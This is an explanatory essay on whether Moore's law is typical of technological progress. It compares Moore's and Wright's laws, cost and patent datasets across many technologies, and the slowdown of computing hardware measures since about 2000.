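# Is Moore's law typical of technological progress?

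## Moore's law, the objection to it, and what "linear in investment" means

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a computer chip, or integrated circuit, doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, described the trend in 1965. ItLasted so long that many people now treat it as the normal pattern of technical progress, and some extend it to artificial intelligence. Critics reply that most technologies improve far more slowly than chips. They also argue that the gains are at most proportional to investment, so a steep curve mostly reflects steeply rising spending. A technology can improve exponentially even if both criticisms are true of it.

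### What Moore observed

Moore was directing research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Integrated circuits had been on the market for only a few years. Moore argued that putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so each component gets cheaper. Beyond some number of components, though, so many chips are defective that the losses outweigh the saving, so the cost per component is lowest at that number. Moore put it at about 50 in 1965 and observed that it had been roughly doubling every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make, and 65,000 by 1975. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", but saw no reason for it to change much within ten years.

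Ten years later the forecast had held up well, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, worked out where the growth had come from. Doubling every year since the first planar transistor of 1959 meant an increase of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for another 32. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", by which designers had filled more of the chip's surface with working components and less of it with the insulation and connections between them. This contribution had been the largest, but Moore expected at most one more factor of four from it, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. The Computer History Museum's *1965* also attributes the revision to his newer data containing more microprocessors, which pack components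 less densely than memory chips do. The 18-month figure often attributed to Moore appears in neither his 1965 paper nor his 1975 one.

### From chips to technology in general

Fifty years after his article, Moore told Courtland (2015), in *The Law That's Not a Law*, that he had thought he was "just showing a local trend". He said people were by then giving his name to almost anything that changes exponentially.

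Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, did more than most to extend Moore's law beyond chips. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted calculating speed per 1,000 dollars for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The series runs from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits, so Moore's law covers only the fifth technique to carry the trend. He argues that each technique follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off as it nears its limits, when another takes over. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil declared that the law "applies to all of technology" and used it to predict when machines would match the human brain. His measurements do not cover all of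 technology. Apart from miniaturisation, they come almost entirely from computing and related fields such as communications, computer memory and DNA sequencing, and for the rest he relies on an analogy with biological evolution.

Kurzweil assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power available. Those two assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. His model reproduces the shortening doubling times in his chart only because he also assumes that spending on computation grows exponentially.

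Later popular versions kept the conclusion but left out the theory behind it. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Rieber and a co-author, collects examples. *Abundance* lists eight "exponentially growing fields", including nanomaterials, robotics and medicine, and *The Second Machine Age* describes technical progress in general as "improving exponentially". The website Big Think summed up Kurzweil's view as the claim that "all technological change occurs at an exponential rate". Rieber objects partly to how the word is used. A quantity grows exponentially in the strict sense if it rises by the same percentage in every period, but people also use the word loosely for anything that gets much better quickly. When Ilkka Tuomi disputed that computing trends were exponential in the strict sense, Kurzweil answered as if Tuomi had called them linear, which he had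 not.

### The objection

In August 2010 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told the Techonomy conference that exponential improvement "is rare". He added, in the version that Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, quote, that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". According to Ubergizmo's *Geeks Have Been Spoiled By Moore's Law* (2010), he allowed some exceptions, among them hard disks, optical fibre, gene sequencing and modelling software, and gave energy as a field where the pattern fails. (His concern about AI is a different one: in a memo of August 2026, which Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) describes, he argued that AI was advancing faster than governments and society were preparing for it.)

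Vaclav Smil, a scholar of energy and its history, quantified the objection in *Moore's Curse*, a 2015 column in IEEE Spectrum. He argued that the success of electronics had raised expectations that other fields could not meet, and that modern life depends heavily on some of those fields, such as food, energy, materials and transport. He calculated average yearly rates of improvement for several of them. The last column below converts each rate into the time the quantity would take to double, or to halve in the case of steel.

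| What changed | Period | Average yearly change | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US corn yield | since 1950 | +2% | 35 years |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | +2.6% | 27 years |
| Light per watt, outdoor lamps | 1881–2014 | +3.1% | 23 years |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | +5.6% | 12 to 13 years |
| Fuel economy of new US cars | 1973–2014 | +2.5% | 28 years |
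| Energy used to make a tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 40 years |

Smil's figures for steam turbines fall in the same range. He concluded that most gains run between 1.5 and 3 percent a year, an order of magnitude slower than Moore's law. For Moore's law he gives 46 percent a year, which is the continuous growth rate for a doubling every 18 months. Compounded annually, an 18-month doubling is a rise of about 59 percent a year, and a two-year doubling is about 41 percent. All three rates are far above 3 percent.

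Moore had an explanation for part of it. He told Courtland that making a transistor smaller improves its performance and reduces the power it dissipates, and that he knew of few other technologies with that advantage. In talks he used to say that a car that had progressed like a chip would get a million miles to the gallon, and an audience member once pointed out that the car would also be two inches long.

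Smil's rates are slow, but steady growth of 2 percent a year is exponential, just as 41 percent is. At 2 percent, the yield doubles every 35 years, and the number of bushels added each year keeps growing. In linear growth, the number added each year stays the same, so the percentage shrinks. Nagy and colleagues answer Gates by arguing that information technologies improve quickly, but that the form of their curve is not special, since beer production and offshore gas pipelines follow the same form at a slower rate. Gates's claim about the speed of computing is well supported, but his claim that exponential improvement is rare has much weaker support.

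However, Smil's averages cannot show whether growth was exponential or linear, because he calculates them from end points, and both kinds of curve can pass through the same two points. New American cars went from 13.5 to 37 miles per gallon in 41 years. Halfway through, steady exponential growth would have reached about 22 miles per gallon and linear growth about 25, so we would need the figures for the years between to know which is closer. Economists have a similar argument about whole economies. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* recounts Thomas Philippon's claim that total factor productivity, the part of an economy's output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, grows linearly, although its growth is usually reported as a yearly percentage.

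An average can also hide a standstill. Travel speed rose from 35 kilometres per hour on ocean liners to 885 on the Boeing 707 of 1958, and has hardly changed since. Extending the calculation to 2014 halves the average rate, giving a figure that describes neither the period before 1958 nor the one after. According to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, single technologies generally follow S-curves, which look exponential only at first. Travel speed fits that description well.

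### Time, production and money

People who argue about the pace of progress often don't say what they are measuring it against. They could measure how much a technology improves each year, each time its cumulative production (the total number of units made to date) doubles, or for a given amount of money or research effort. Moore and Smil both measure progress against time. The claim that progress is "linear in investment" is about money, so a yearly percentage can neither support nor refute it unless we also know how fast investment was growing.

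Specialists disagree about which comparison is most useful. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, argue that users of such trends need to think harder about how time relates to measures of effort such as cumulative production. In their 2014 working paper, they also tried patents as a measure of effort. They concluded that a trend over time describes long-run change better when the data come from many designs, while a curve against production may suit one design in one factory.

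For change over time, the basic quantity is the growth rate, the percentage by which something rises in a year. Applied to performance, or to performance per dollar, it is the improvement rate. The doubling time follows from it: for small rates it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. For change against production or money, the usual tool is a power law:

performance = constant × input^r

The exponent r is the elasticity, the percentage rise in performance that goes with a one percent rise in the input. Doubling the input multiplies performance by 2^r. If r is one, the relation is linear, and doubling the input doubles performance. If r is below one, the relation is sublinear, and each further unit of input adds less performance than the one before. With r at 0.5, for instance, the input must quadruple for performance to double. If r is above one, the relation is superlinear, and each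 further unit adds more. The same technology can be sublinear with respect to one input and superlinear with respect to another, so these terms mean little unless the input is specified.

"Linear in investment" means that performance has an elasticity of one with respect to cumulative investment, so each dollar invested adds the same amount of performance. If investors put in the same sum every year, cumulative investment rises in a straight line and so does performance. If they raise the sum by 20 percent every year, cumulative investment soon grows by about 20 percent a year, and performance grows exponentially at the same rate.

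### How Moore's law and Wright's law can both hold

To compare technologies as different as beer and memory chips, researchers need a common measure, and Nagy and colleagues use the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. In those terms the generalised Moore's law is the hypothesis that a technology's unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year, at a rate peculiar to that technology:

cost = B·exp(−mt)

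Here t is time in years, m is the rate of decline and B is a constant that sets the starting level.

The rival hypothesis goes back to the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright. His 1936 article, as *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* describes it, dealt with the average labour cost of aeroplanes, which fell each time the number built doubled. Wright's law in its general form is the hypothesis that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

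cost = B·x^(−w)

In this formula, x is cumulative production, w measures how strongly cost responds to it, and B is again a constant, but with a different value. A graph of this relation is called an experience curve. The learning rate is the percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, which equals 1 − 2^(−w). Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* reports a 20 percent fall for every doubling of installed solar capacity, which makes w about 0.32. Most producers get some such benefit early on, just as a second pizza takes less extra work than the first. But Our World in Data points out that it is exceptional for the percentage to stay about the same over repeated doublings.

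Moore's law and Wright's law have quite different economic implications. If cost depends only on time, as in Moore's law, progress continues at the same pace whatever anyone does, and a buyer need only wait for lower prices. Wright's law is usually interpreted to mean that people learn by making things, with cumulative production as a proxy for their total effort. If so, a government or company that wants cheaper solar panels can make costs fall faster by building more of them.

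Yet the two can be impossible to tell apart. Nagy and colleagues credit the explanation to Sahal, who considered what happens when cumulative production itself grows exponentially, at a rate g:

x = A·exp(gt)

Solving this for time gives t = ln(x/A)/g. Putting that into the generalised Moore's law gives

cost = B·exp(−(m/g)·ln(x/A)) = B·A^(m/g)·x^(−m/g)

The first two factors on the right are constants, so the equation is Wright's law with w = m/g. Both laws then hold at once, and the historical records fit this relation closely. The relation does not identify the cause, because w is the ratio of the two rates whether production drives cost down, falling cost attracts buyers and so raises production, or each changes independently.

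If a technology's unit cost falls 10 percent a year while its cumulative production grows 25 percent a year, then in continuous terms m is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and g is ln(1.25), or 0.223. Dividing m by g gives a w of about 0.47, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 28 percent. Output per dollar, the inverse of unit cost, rises about 11 percent a year and doubles every 6.6 years. The table covers thirty years, with cumulative production and output per dollar both starting at 1.

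| Year | Cumulative production | Unit cost | Output per dollar | Gain in output per dollar for each unit of production added over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | – |
| 10 | 9.3 | 35 | 2.9 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 87 | 12 | 8.2 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 808 | 4.2 | 23.6 | 0.02 |

The table supports both an enthusiastic and a sceptical view of progress. Output per dollar grows exponentially with time, nearly tripling every decade, but sublinearly with cumulative production, with an elasticity of 0.47. Each unit added in the third decade raises output per dollar by about a tenth as much as a unit added in the first.

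The result changes again if the input is money. If price follows cost, buyers pay 10 percent less per unit each year for 25 percent more units, so their spending grows by 12.5 percent a year, half as fast as production. The elasticity of output per dollar with respect to cumulative spending is then about 0.89, which is close to linear. For any technology with a w above 0.5, or a learning rate above about 29 percent, output per dollar would be superlinear in spending even where it is sublinear in units produced. None of this spending is research spending, which may grow at a different rate.

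Economists who study research often use another measure, research productivity, which is the percentage growth in performance divided by the research effort that produced it. It can fall even when returns are high by the definitions above. Suppose that performance rises with the square of cumulative effort, which is superlinear, and that effort grows 10 percent a year. Performance then improves by 21 percent a year, but each improvement takes 10 percent more effort than the one before, so research productivity falls by about 9 percent a year. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't prove that the elasticity is below one.

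### When production stops growing

Sahal's result depends on exponential growth in production, and no industry can expand for ever. While output in the example grows 25 percent a year, the latest year's output is a fifth of everything ever made. Suppose that the factories then stop expanding and make the same quantity every year. Cumulative production now rises linearly, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

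If Wright's law is true, unit cost falls 8 percent in the first year of constant output, 3 percent in the tenth and 2 percent in the twentieth. Each halving of cost requires cumulative production to grow to 4.3 times its previous level, which at constant output takes about 17 years the first time and more than 70 the second. If the generalised Moore's law is true, cost keeps halving every 6.6 years. After twenty years, unit cost is 47 percent of its starting level under Wright's law and 12 percent under Moore's.

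If Wright's law is more accurate than Moore's law, anyone who projects a cost trend forward in time is also assuming that production will keep growing at its old pace. Industries whose output levelled off or shrank would best show which law is more accurate, but Nagy and colleagues found that annual production rarely fell much in the technologies they collected.

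## Cost records and patents compared across many technologies

### Six laws tested on 62 technologies

To test whether cost follows time or production, researchers need yearly records of cost and production for many technologies. Nagy and colleagues assembled such records in the Performance Curve Database at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Their data covered 62 technologies from chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other fields, in series of 10 to 39 years. They used every series they could find that had no gaps, included production as well as cost or price, and measured a unit whose function stayed the same throughout.

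They then compared six formulas for unit cost. Most bear the names of the people who proposed them.

| Law | What unit cost depends on | How well it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore, generalised | Time | Slightly worse than Wright at long range |
| Goddard | The current year's production | Worst at short range |
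| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | The current year's production and earlier cumulative production | Worst at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. For each technology, they took a past year, fitted each formula to the data available by then, forecast the cost in later years and compared the forecasts with the record. This guards against formulas flexible enough to fit any past data. Nordhaus's formula fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison, which used 37,745 forecast errors from the other five.

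Errors grew with the length of the forecast. The abstract gives a rate of 2.5 percent a year, but this is for the square root of the logarithmic error and makes costs look much more predictable than they are. A typical cost forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. The choice of law made little difference to the errors, which varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

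Wright's law and Moore's law predicted costs almost equally well, though Moore's law was less accurate over long horizons, by a margin on the edge of statistical significance. Goddard's formula, which ignores production in earlier years, was nearly as accurate. Nagy and colleagues infer that economies of scale account for much of the predictability.

Wright's law also had an advantage because its forecasts used actual later production figures, which real forecasters don't have. Someone in 1980 forecasting a product's cost in 1990 would have had to guess how many units the industry would make in between. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison with a different statistical method on 51 technologies, most of them from the same database. They also gave Wright's law the true production figures, and it was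 still only slightly more accurate.

The reason for the tie is that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, which, as Sahal showed, makes the two laws equivalent. Yearly output does fluctuate, but adding it up smooths the fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues work out by how much. If output grows at a rate g, and its growth fluctuates from year to year with variance σ², then the growth of cumulative production fluctuates with a variance of about

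σ² · tanh(g/2)

If output grows 10 percent a year, cumulative production fluctuates only about 22 percent as much as output does. Because cumulative production grows at a nearly steady rate, cost records alone can hardly show whether costs follow it or simply follow time.

Evidence from cases where effort did not grow steadily is mixed. According to Lafond and colleagues, Magee's group found that costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where the yearly number of patents, their measure of effort, did not grow exponentially. This favours time as the explanation. During the Second World War, by contrast, output of military goods soared because of the war, not because they had become cheaper. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a later study of those goods by Lafond and others, which found that growing experience and a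 trend over time contributed about equally to the fall in cost. If that holds more widely, Moore's and Wright's laws are both partly right, and raising production speeds up progress, but by less than Wright's law alone implies.

### How steady the trends are

Drawing a line through past costs assumes that cost returns to the line after every disturbance. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that each year's cost starts from wherever the previous year's ended:

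log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + n

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. The random disturbance n has typical size K. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. Its disturbances have lasting effects. If a shortage of raw materials raises the cost by a tenth, the forecasts for all later years also rise by a tenth.

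The model also predicts how wrong its own forecasts should be. For a forecaster who estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ reflects future disturbances, and τ²/m reflects uncertainty about the drift. When the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the two terms are equal at a forecast horizon of five years, but at twenty years the second is four times the first.

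Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. They removed the discrepancy by letting part of each year's disturbance carry over into the next. Forecasts also improved as they used more past years, up to 16, as expected if each technology improves at a roughly constant rate. At horizons beyond 11 years, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few of the series are long enough to test this.

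For a technology near the middle of the range, cost falls about 7 percent a year and K is about 0.07. Given twenty years of data, the model forecasts that cost will halve in ten years. About two times in three, the actual cost should be between a third and three quarters of today's. That is accurate enough to be useful in planning, but "law" is a strong word for a trend with this much uncertainty.

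Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve less steadily, with a higher K. For DRAM, the main type of memory chip in computers, the price had a drift of −0.45 and K was 0.38. With disturbances of that size, the price would hardly fall at all in about one year in six.

### Where chips fall in the range

Among the 53 technologies, the yearly fall in cost runs from 1 percent for carbon black, a filler used in tyres, to 57 percent for DNA sequencing. The median is about 7 percent, which doubles output per dollar every ten years. This is more than twice the top of Smil's usual range of 1.5 to 3 percent, but far below the rates for chips such as transistors (39 percent) and DRAM (36 percent). Chips belong to a small group, along with DNA sequencing, hard disks (44 percent) and laser diodes (30 percent), whose costs fall by at least 30 percent a year. No other technology in the sample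 exceeds 12 percent.

Chips are much less unusual if we measure progress against production. The table below lists some of the 51 technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied, with logarithmic rates converted into ordinary percentages. The elasticity is the percentage change in output per dollar for each 1% increase in cumulative production.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Elasticity | Learning rate |
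|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 45% | 84% | 0.91 | 47% |
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 0.85 | 44% |
| Ammonia | 7% | 11% | 0.74 | 40% |
| DRAM | 36% | 89% | 0.68 | 38% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 37% | 0.38 | 23% |
| Laser diodes | 25% | 128% | 0.27 | 17% |
| Beer | 4% | 16% | 0.24 | 15% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 0.07 | 5% |

Transistors rank 13th of the 51 by elasticity and DRAM 20th. Ammonia, a bulk chemical used mainly for fertiliser, has a slightly higher learning rate than DRAM, but its cost fell only about a fifth as fast because its cumulative production grew by 11 percent a year while DRAM's grew by 89 percent. Faster growth in production is therefore a large part of how chips differ from other technologies, though it may be a result of falling prices as much as a cause. Fast growth in production does not guarantee fast improvement. Cumulative production of wind turbines grew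 by 43 percent a year, but their cost fell by only 4 percent a year.

Of the 51 elasticities that Lafond and colleagues list, 44 are below one, including those for both kinds of chip.

The other seven, with elasticities from 1.2 to 2.8, are probably less remarkable than they look. Production of all seven grew by about 6 percent a year or less, and when growth is that slow, a correction for missing early records inflates the elasticity. Records rarely go back to a product's beginnings, so Lafond and colleagues estimate earlier output by dividing the first recorded year's production by its growth rate. For milk, whose production grew 0.8 percent a year, this makes earlier output about 125 times that of the first recorded year. Cumulative production then hardly grows, so even slow progress gives a high elasticity.

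Gains are larger relative to buyers' spending than relative to units produced. Of the 44 technologies with an elasticity below one, 23 are above 0.5, which means that output per dollar rises more than proportionally with buyers' spending if prices follow costs. For DRAM, the elasticity with respect to spending is about 2. Gains are therefore at most proportional to investment for most of these technologies if investment means units produced, but more than proportional for many of them if it means buyers' spending.

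### Speed and form

Nagy and colleagues replied to Gates that information technology improves unusually fast but follows the same pattern as other technologies. Their evidence was that the same formulas, with different constants, forecast progress in chips and chemicals about equally well.

The evidence for exponential improvement is much stronger for fast technologies than for slow ones. Suppose a product's cost falls 7 percent a year for 15 years, so that output per dollar roughly triples. Halfway through, a straight line between the first and last values of output per dollar would be only about 15 percent above the exponential curve. Random disturbances of the usual size would move the cost by about that much. One therefore cannot tell from a single series like this whether growth was exponential or linear, and many of the series are no longer than this. This doubt does not arise for transistors,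 whose price fell by a factor of roughly a hundred million in under four decades.

Nagy and colleagues suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over short periods. In their earlier work, information technologies improved faster than exponentially.

Koh and Magee assembled longer series in two papers, on information technology in 2006 and on energy technology in 2008. They tracked functions, such as storing information or energy, so a series could continue when one device replaced another. Improvement was roughly exponential in both fields but slower in energy. Farmer and Lafond cite this work among studies suggesting that exponential improvement extends well beyond computing, though usually at much lower rates.

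Tracking a function rather than a single device also affects how often S-curves appear. Singh and colleagues argue that S-curves describe short stretches of progress, or the products of a single firm, and that progress across a whole field remains exponential. Kurzweil described computing the same way, but Smil's data on travel speeds show that a new device does not always arrive to continue the trend.

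### What the cost records leave out

None of these samples is representative of technology in general. Lafond and colleagues warn of "a strong sample bias" because the database consists largely of previously published experience curves. Products that failed within ten years could not meet the conditions for inclusion, and people had little reason to plot experience curves for products that never got cheaper.

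Chemicals, counting metals such as aluminium, make up 39 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, and much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The median fall in cost of 7 percent a year therefore largely reflects the chemical industry of the mid-twentieth century, when output of many of these products was growing by around 10 percent a year or more.

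Farmer and Lafond also dropped, from their original 66, 13 technologies whose improvement was not statistically significant. These included crude oil, petrol, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14 percent a year in their data. Some of the 13 may well have been improving. The cost of corn, for example, fell by 2 percent a year on average, but it fluctuated too much for the test to distinguish the fall from chance. Still, about a fifth of the technologies showed no clear improvement, even though the collection already favoured technologies that improve.

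Raw material prices are even further from Moore's law. Farmer and Lafond report that they and other collaborators examined the prices of more than a hundred minerals and found that none changed by as much as a factor of ten over a century. Even a tenfold change would average only 2.3 percent a year.

Unit cost understates progress in products whose quality has risen. A television set, for example, counts as one unit however good its picture is. According to Farmer and Lafond, correcting every series for quality would have taken a prohibitive amount of work, and dropping every doubtful series would have left them with little data. Missing failures have the opposite effect and make progress look faster than it was, but nobody knows how large either error is.

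### Predicting rates from patents

Singh and colleagues tried to cover more fields by using patents, which exist even where nobody has measured performance over time. Earlier work had suggested that improvement rates could be estimated from patents. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) describes a model by Benson and Magee in which patent citations and dates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in improvement rates across 28 fields. Those rates ranged from 3 to 65 percent a year.

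Singh and colleagues began by sorting 5.1 million American patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into technologies. The patent office had filed each patent under both an American and an international classification. They paired every class in one system with every class in the other, and treated a pair as a technology domain if the two classes shared at least 100 patents and more than chance would produce. The two classes for internal combustion engines, for example, share 20,575 patents. Image projectors and electrical switchboards share two, fewer than the roughly nine expected by chance, so they excluded that pair. They assigned patents that fit several domains to the largest one. This left 1,757 domains, which cover 97 percent of the patents.

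To predict how fast each domain improves, they used the network of citations between patents. A patent is central if it lies on many of the citation paths that connect other patents. Because age and local citing habits affect centrality, they compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 randomly shuffled versions of the network. In these versions, each patent kept the same number of citations, with the same ages. They then scored each patent from 0 to 1 by its rank among patents granted in the same year.

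For 30 technologies with measured rates, they fitted a formula that relates the improvement rate to X, the average score of a domain's patents:

predicted rate = exp(6.217·X − 4.974) × a correction for working in logarithms

Without the correction, an average score of 0.4 gives a rate of 8 percent a year, 0.5 gives 15 percent, 0.6 gives 29 percent and 0.7 gives 54 percent. The formula gives rates below 25 percent a year for nearly 83 percent of all 1,757 domains, and below 12.5 percent for more than 60 percent of them. The slowest domains include candles, handles and clothes hangers, and the fastest 20 all involve software.

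Singh and colleagues count 201 domains, or 11 percent, as improving faster than integrated circuits, for which they use a rate of 36.5 percent a year from earlier work. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives the same rate under a chart, but also quotes Magee as giving 42 percent, "from Moore's law". The two figures probably describe the same trend, calculated differently. Doubling every two years is a rise of 41 percent a year when compounded annually, but 35 percent as a continuous rate, which is the kind Singh and colleagues use. On that definition, 36.5 percent means doubling every 1.9 years. Magee may instead have meant the method's own prediction for semiconductor devices, which is 42.6 percent in the 2020 version. Raising the threshold to 42 percent could only shorten the list of 201 domains.

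The share of slow technologies also depends on whether we count every domain equally. Doing so gives candles, with 124 patents, the same weight as semiconductor devices, with more than 230,000. Among the 50 largest domains, which hold 39 percent of all patents, only 27 have predicted rates below 25 percent, and 19 exceed 36.5 percent. Fast improvement, though rare across all domains, is therefore much more common in those with the most patents.

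All of these rates are predictions, and the 30 technologies behind the formula cover less than 15 percent of patents. The formula is least reliable at the extremes. It can never predict stagnation or decline, because even a score of zero gives about 0.7 percent a year. The 2020 version predicts 229 percent a year for software that manages computer networks, far above 65 percent, the highest rate in the 28 fields measured earlier. Even read as an ordinary yearly percentage, 229 percent would mean an improvement of about 150,000-fold in ten years. Singh and colleagues say that long-run measurements have rarely, if ever, been made in software, so there is little data to check this prediction against. The finding that most domains improve by less than 25 percent a year is better supported, since many of the measured technologies fall in that range.

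Singh and colleagues support their predictions by noting that they have a similar distribution to the rates Farmer and Lafond measured, with many slow technologies and a few very fast ones. But an exponential formula tends to produce that shape whether or not the individual predictions are right. A better test would be to compare the predictions with new measurements in fields that weren't used to fit the formula. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the method. According to MIT News, they have applied for a patent on it and founded a company, TechNext, to develop it.

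The number of patents in a domain explained only about 2 percent of the variation in predicted rates. Singh and colleagues treat patent counts as a proxy for research effort and conclude that ideas from other fields matter more than effort within a domain. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rates are themselves predicted from patents and the scoring removes some of the effect of a field's size. It also compares different fields. Batteries may improve more slowly than software at any level of effort, but still improve faster if companies spent more on them. Testing whether gains are proportional to investment requires data on spending and performance in the same field over time.

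## Computing hardware: which measures followed Moore's law

Computing has unusually long and detailed records, which show that Moore's law describes some measures much better than others. Moore counted transistors, but computer buyers care about speed, storage and price. For decades all of these improved together. Improvement in most of them slowed between about 1998 and 2012, at different times and for different reasons.

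### When each measure slowed

In 2014 Muehlhauser and Rieber checked whether several of these trends were still exponential. The table combines their findings with later figures.

| Measure | Fast period | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubled about every two years | A factor of 15 behind that trend by 2018 |
| Clock speed | Grew exponentially until 2004 | Almost flat |
| Speed of a single processor | About 52% a year from the mid-1980s | 3% in 2017 |
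| DRAM capacity per chip | Quadrupled every three years for 20 years | Doubled every two years from 1998, then only once from 2006 to 2010 |
| SRAM cost | Fell steeply from 1980 to 1990 | Fell more slowly |
| Hard-disk cost per gigabyte | Fell exponentially for about 30 years | Rose after October 2011, then stayed fairly flat to 2014 |
| Computation per dollar | Grew exponentially | Still growing, mainly in specialised chips |

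Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, stopped rising most abruptly. It rose from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, then levelled off at around 3.5 billion. According to the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), this happened because faster clocks need more power, and chips already used about as much as made economic sense. Kurzweil's 2005 book used an industry forecast to extend the trend to 2016, but actual speeds fell well short.

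A single processor's speed depends on its design as well as its clock. According to Hennessy's textbook on computer architecture, speed grew 25 percent a year before the mid-1980s and about 52 percent a year after, because designs improved. Most of this growth ended when clock speeds stopped rising. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) reports that Bill Dally of the chip designer Nvidia had predicted growth of 19 percent a year but found it was closer to 5 percent. In 2018 the computer architect David Patterson said that speed had risen 3 percent the previous year, according to Slashdot's *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018). At 3 percent a year, speed takes 23 years to double, compared with 20 months at 52 percent.

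Patterson also said that chips were by then a factor of 15 behind Moore's law, or almost four missed doublings. If the slowdown began around 2000, transistor counts had been doubling about every three and a half years since. Henry Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, says the law held for longer, about five decades. The date it stopped holding depends on whose chips one counts and how large a shortfall one allows.

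The DRAM figures in the table correspond to yearly growth of 59 percent, then 41 percent, then 19 percent. Capacity per dollar slowed as well. SRAM, the faster memory built into processors, has become particularly hard to shrink. For the 3-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, TechInsights' *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* reports that density rose 1.6 times for logic but less than 1.3 times for memory. (Names like "3-nanometre" now label a generation of manufacturing and no longer measure any part of the transistor.)

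Floods in Thailand, rather than physical limits, interrupted the fall in hard disk prices. The floods destroyed several factories in October 2011, and prices rose. Companies that had budgeted for ever cheaper storage struggled to offer their services at the planned prices. Nearly three years later, disk prices had not returned to the old trend. This lasting departure fits Farmer and Lafond's random walk better than a fixed trend line.

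Muehlhauser and Rieber found the trend in computation per dollar intact, but economists disagree about it. The official American price index showed chip prices barely falling. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue that the index has probably been biased since the early 2000s. It compares the price of the same model over time, and Intel had largely stopped cutting the price of a processor as it aged, so the index missed the gains that came with new models. They prefer hedonic indexes, which estimate the price of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites their estimate that Intel's prices fell 42 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Kenneth Flamm (2021) also adjusts prices for quality, but he finds that price declines slowed for memory chips, custom chips and Intel's processors.

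### How designers got round each limit

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were faster and used less power, as Moore had mentioned, so a new chip could hold more of them and run them faster without getting hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. It broke down because very small transistors leak current. Designers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but could no longer speed them all up without overheating the chip.

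Intel responded in 2004 by turning to chips with several processors, or cores, running side by side. Transistors were still getting cheaper, as Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* points out, so extra cores were affordable. Total computation per chip kept growing, but only programs that could divide their work among the cores benefited. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

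The next step was to build chips for particular kinds of work. While ordinary processors were improving by 50% a year, a specialised chip soon lost its advantage, so few companies thought designing one was worth the cost. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* argues that the slowdown made specialised chips more worthwhile and pushed work such as deep learning, the method behind current AI, onto graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips do fewer things than an ordinary processor but do them better, because they carry out thousands of similar calculations at once.

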